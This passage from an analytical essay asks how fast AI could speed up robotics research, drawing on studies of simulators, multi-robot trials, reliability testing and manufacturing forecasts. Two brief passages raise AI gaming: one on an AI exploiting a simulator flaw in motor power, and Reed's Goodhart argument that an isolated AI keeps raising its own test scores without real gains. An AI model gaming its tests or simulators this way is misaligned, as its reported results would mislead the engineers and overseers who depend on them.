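The 60% is a made-up figure, and the true share must vary enormously. Rudin and colleagues trained their walking policy in simulation, so trials on the real robot can't have taken much of the total computing and practice time. For a new artificial muscle, physical trials might take up nearly all of the total. The calculation also assumes that the AI runs the same trials as a human team would, with less waiting in between. A better researcher might need fewer trials.

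### How fast AI already does the desk work

The most direct measurements come from Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day programming four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use the AI model Claude. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

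Much of the difference between the two teams came from connecting a computer to the robot. The team without Claude believed some incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. Neither team got a robot to bring back the ball by itself.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks in three trials with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

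| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams had finished | All five timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

On the four shared tasks, the model was about 19 times as fast as the team that had used an earlier Claude, and 38 times as fast as the team without it. An experienced roboticist would presumably have been faster than both teams, so the speed-up over an expert would be smaller.

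Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but without enough control. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a fetching program that worked, so the robot's body wasn't the problem. The computer reports within seconds whether a camera has connected, whereas steering a rolling ball requires watching how it responds to each nudge. So the experiment shows a large speed-up for the part of the work that was already quick to check. It also didn't include developing the low-level policy that moves the robot's legs.

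AI systems can manage that kind of project in simulation, at least with some supervision. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), Claude ran experiments to train four-legged robots to walk, with brief instructions from a person. It edited the code, divided the work among four graphics processors and queued new jobs when old ones stalled.

AI models have done worse at designing the robot itself. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 51 robot-engineering tasks, all in simulation. One was to design a wheeled base that could carry several different robot arms. Most of the designs were structurally valid, but all nine models scored zero for stability when their base carried the arm that suited it least. The instructions had listed stability as a requirement, but the models didn't work out what would happen under load. An AI researcher that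 makes such mistakes needs more physical trials, however quickly it produces each design.

### Why physical trials are slow

In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare improving a robot with improving software. Testing new code takes some computing, and a failed version does no lasting harm because the programmer can restore the previous one. A robot's trial also takes robot time, wears down the gripper, and requires someone or something to put the objects back afterwards. A trial can break objects too, and restoring the earlier software does not repair them.

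*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that results also vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers have to repeat each trial many times. Suppose a change raises a robot's success rate from 90% to 95%. A standard statistical test needs about 430 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes per attempt, testing both versions takes about 29 hours on one robot. Thinking faster doesn't shorten that time, and a project might involve hundreds of such changes.

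The three main ways to reduce this time are to do more testing in simulation, use more robots at once, and choose experiments that reveal more.

### Simulators that learn from failed robots

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often designs that work in a simulator also work in reality. AI agents designed small robots from motors, brick-compatible parts and sometimes a 3D-printed part to cross obstacles such as walls, gaps and ropes. People then built the designs that had passed in simulation.

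The first simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none crossed its real obstacle in 44 total tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears slid out of place.

Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. It asked people for simple measurements, such as how much weight a joint could hold before giving way. One measurement showed that a friction pin was less than a fifth as strong as it was in the simulator. Claude also compared videos of real runs with the simulated versions and added missing effects. With the new simulator, 73% of the designs that passed at the two easier levels also worked in reality. The agents then watched videos of the failures and redesigned those robots once, which raised the figure to 93%.

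People spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, or about 1.8 hours each. The agents tried 12,774 designs in simulation. Building, repairing and testing all of those at the same rate would have taken about 22,700 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. The simulator saved most of that time even though it was often wrong, because a few real failures were enough to correct it.

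These very simple machines each followed a fixed schedule of motor speeds and couldn't react to anything. A machine passed if it succeeded once in up to three tries. At the hardest level, the agents solved only 48% of the tasks, even in simulation. A good model of plastic joints also doesn't help researchers simulate cloth.

Simulators can also make impossible hardware look good. In *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), a language model designed flexible robots shaped like an elephant's trunk. Researchers built three of them, and they performed much as they had in simulation. But the researchers couldn't build some other designs that had worked in simulation, because the simulator ignored the size, weight and heat of the motors. Those designs needed more power for their weight than almost any real motor can supply. An AI designing a robot hand could easily exploit the same error, because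 robot hands lack motors that are both small and powerful.

### Eight robots are not eight times as fast

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run their own experiments on real robot arms. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into four-millimetre holes, inserting a graphics card and cutting a zip tie. People first helped the agents build a system that could tell success from failure and put the objects back after each attempt. The agents then worked without help, reading research papers, changing the training code, testing the results and copying good ideas from one another.

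The agents got success rates up to 99%, though the robot could retry up to eight times within an attempt. Using eight robots instead of one made the work only about two and a half times as fast. It cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

One reason is that agents in a larger group spent more of their time reading about one another's experiments, which left their robots idle. The amount of text they processed also grew much faster than the number of robots. Better coordination might fix some of this, but some is unavoidable. If one experiment depends on the result of another, the two can't run at the same time, however many robots are available.

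Tests on real robots also revealed problems that had not appeared in simulation. All three AI systems that Xiao and colleagues compared could solve the block task in a simulator, but only one could solve it on a real robot.

Extra robots can shorten reliability tests, depending on how the robots fail. Moravec's customers were satisfied with six months between mistakes. To be 95% confident that a robot averages at least six months, a company needs about 18 months of total operation without a mistake. If mistakes happen at random, 180 robots could provide that in three days. But if a gearbox wears out in its fifth month, a three-day test won't reveal it, however many robots are tested. Engineers can speed up the wear with heavier loads and constant use, but then they have to work out how wear in the test corresponds to wear in normal use.

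### Choosing better experiments

A good researcher also needs fewer trials because it starts with better guesses. In the *RoboBuilder* experiments, two search programs with no engineering knowledge had the same parts and the same number of simulations as the agents. The search programs passed none of the tasks, while the agents passed 98% at the easiest level. The strongest agent succeeded with its first idea in more than half its runs.

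Researchers can also carry lessons from one task to the next. After the pin experiments, Xiao and colleagues had the agents write down what they had learned. They gave those notes to new agents working on the graphics card, and the new agents then reached a high success rate.

If this kind of learning built on itself, each robot project would be faster than the last. Luo and colleagues found several studies in which physical experience improved later learning or the training method, but none had yet isolated a gain that came from an AI getting better at making such improvements. The evidence supports the idea that an AI could do robotics research faster, but it doesn't yet show that the AI would keep getting faster.

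### Could a data centre run out of things to practise on?

Tom Reed thinks that AI companies will run into a bigger obstacle than slow experiments. His argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is about skills in general and mentions robotics only in passing:

1. Most skills come only from practising them.
2. For most skills, AI companies have no suitable data for a model to practise on.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
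4. Simulations don't fill the gap, because an AI can't tell whether it has simulated a task correctly if it has never done the real one.
5. So AI will acquire most skills only as people put it to work in the economy, which is slow.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its scores on its own tests without becoming much better at the real tasks.

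This has already happened on a small scale. Fifteen robots passed the first *RoboBuilder* simulator but failed on the real course. In *RLE-Bench*, agents could check their policies as they worked, but the final robustness test included disturbances they hadn't seen. Their scores fell by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 on another.

But the *RoboBuilder* agents recovered after some bench measurements and a few dozen filmed runs, so a fairly small amount of real data can sometimes repair a bad simulation. Reed also argues that some data can't exist in advance because it depends on what customers turn out to want, but this reason doesn't transfer well to robotics. A company can measure the friction of a wet plate in a laboratory without selling any robots, and it can buy robots and plates to practise with.

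His argument is stronger for the variety of real homes and for deciding what counts as a good job. No laboratory has every kind of sock, and only the owner can say whether a kitchen is clean enough. So an AI might solve most of the physical problem using robots in a warehouse and still need years of use in customers' homes to make the robot dependable.

### Is the rest ordinary engineering?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much of the difficulty is in the robot's body. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

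Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because of their software. She asks whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. Perhaps nobody knows how, or nobody has had a good enough reason to pay for it. In the second case, the remaining work is ordinary engineering, which means combining known parts, testing them and fixing whatever breaks. A researcher-level AI should be good at that, and a company with a capable control policy to sell would have a reason to pay for the hand.

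The Beijing half-marathon gives her view some support. The winning time fell by more than two thirds in a year, partly because of better cooling, which took no new physics. But running is a kind of movement robots already did well, and it doesn't need hands.

Lee thinks that hands are further off and that durability may be harder still. A human body works for decades and heals when cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would cost too much to keep repairing, even if it otherwise worked well. He suggests that matching the body might take a technology completely different from steel and plastic, and that aircraft engineers still can't match birds either, since no machine they build flies as efficiently and lands on a branch.

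The comparison with birds also suggests a way around the problem, since airlines never needed planes that could land on branches. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit the robots, for example with bigger knobs. That would work better in a factory than in an old house.

The ordinary-engineering view is plausible for a robot that does most industrial work, but it is still mostly a guess for a hand as strong, small, sensitive and durable as a person's. ARIA is funding new materials, which suggests that existing parts may not be enough.

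### From one good robot to a hundred million

Finding a working design and manufacturing it in large numbers are separate jobs, and some of the longest forecasts are mainly about manufacturing. Cotra and Lee's main estimates are of when "self-sufficient AI" will arrive, not when someone will build a good robot. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with enough robots, mines, power stations and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

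Lee expects manufacturing to take 10 to 20 years, from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. His favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. When he visited the company six years earlier, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he mentions repairs, reliability and thin profits. He doesn't think the robots needed a major breakthrough.

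Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) makes the case for much faster growth. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates how quickly robots could double their own numbers if AI controlled them as well as people control their bodies. One estimate goes like this:

- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
- A robot could work day and night, which triples its output, and work twice as productively as the average person. That makes its work worth $240,000 a year.
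- If the robot costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months.

Forethought considers this estimate too optimistic because growing that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, when they currently take a year or two. Correcting for construction time raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Free AI labour would make the robots cheaper to build, which lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

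A second method gives a similar answer. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to match the value of those assets. (Forethought prints these figures as billions, which must be a mistake.) Forethought expects better management by AI to reduce this to a year or less. Both methods are rough, as Forethought says, and the second counts a dollar's worth of shampoo the same as a dollar's worth of machine tools.

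Forethought and Lee are closer on manufacturing than they first appear. At one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to 100 million would take about 13 years, and reaching a billion would take about 17, both well within Lee's range. They disagree mostly about whether growth would speed up. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as experience makes them cheaper to build. If so, reaching 100 million would take about two to eight years.

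Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but he doubts anyone can predict how long it will take to make the robots reliable enough to mass-produce. He also points out that factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip plant from failing. Cotra replies that AI systems could learn this on the job or work it out by trial and error.

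Forethought's calculation assumes robots that can already do any physical task, so it doesn't estimate how long designing them would take. It answers the claim that good robots would remain rare for 50 years, but not the claim that nobody will know how to build one for 50 years. Answering the second claim requires looking at prototypes and physical trials.

Robots might stay scarce for years after an AI had designed a good one. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers in the meantime, advising them through phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. It estimates that this could increase physical output about tenfold, as workers and companies became more productive and people who had lost office jobs took up manual work. Lee also thinks AI could run an economy this way at least a decade before robots could affordably replace the workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put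 up with it.
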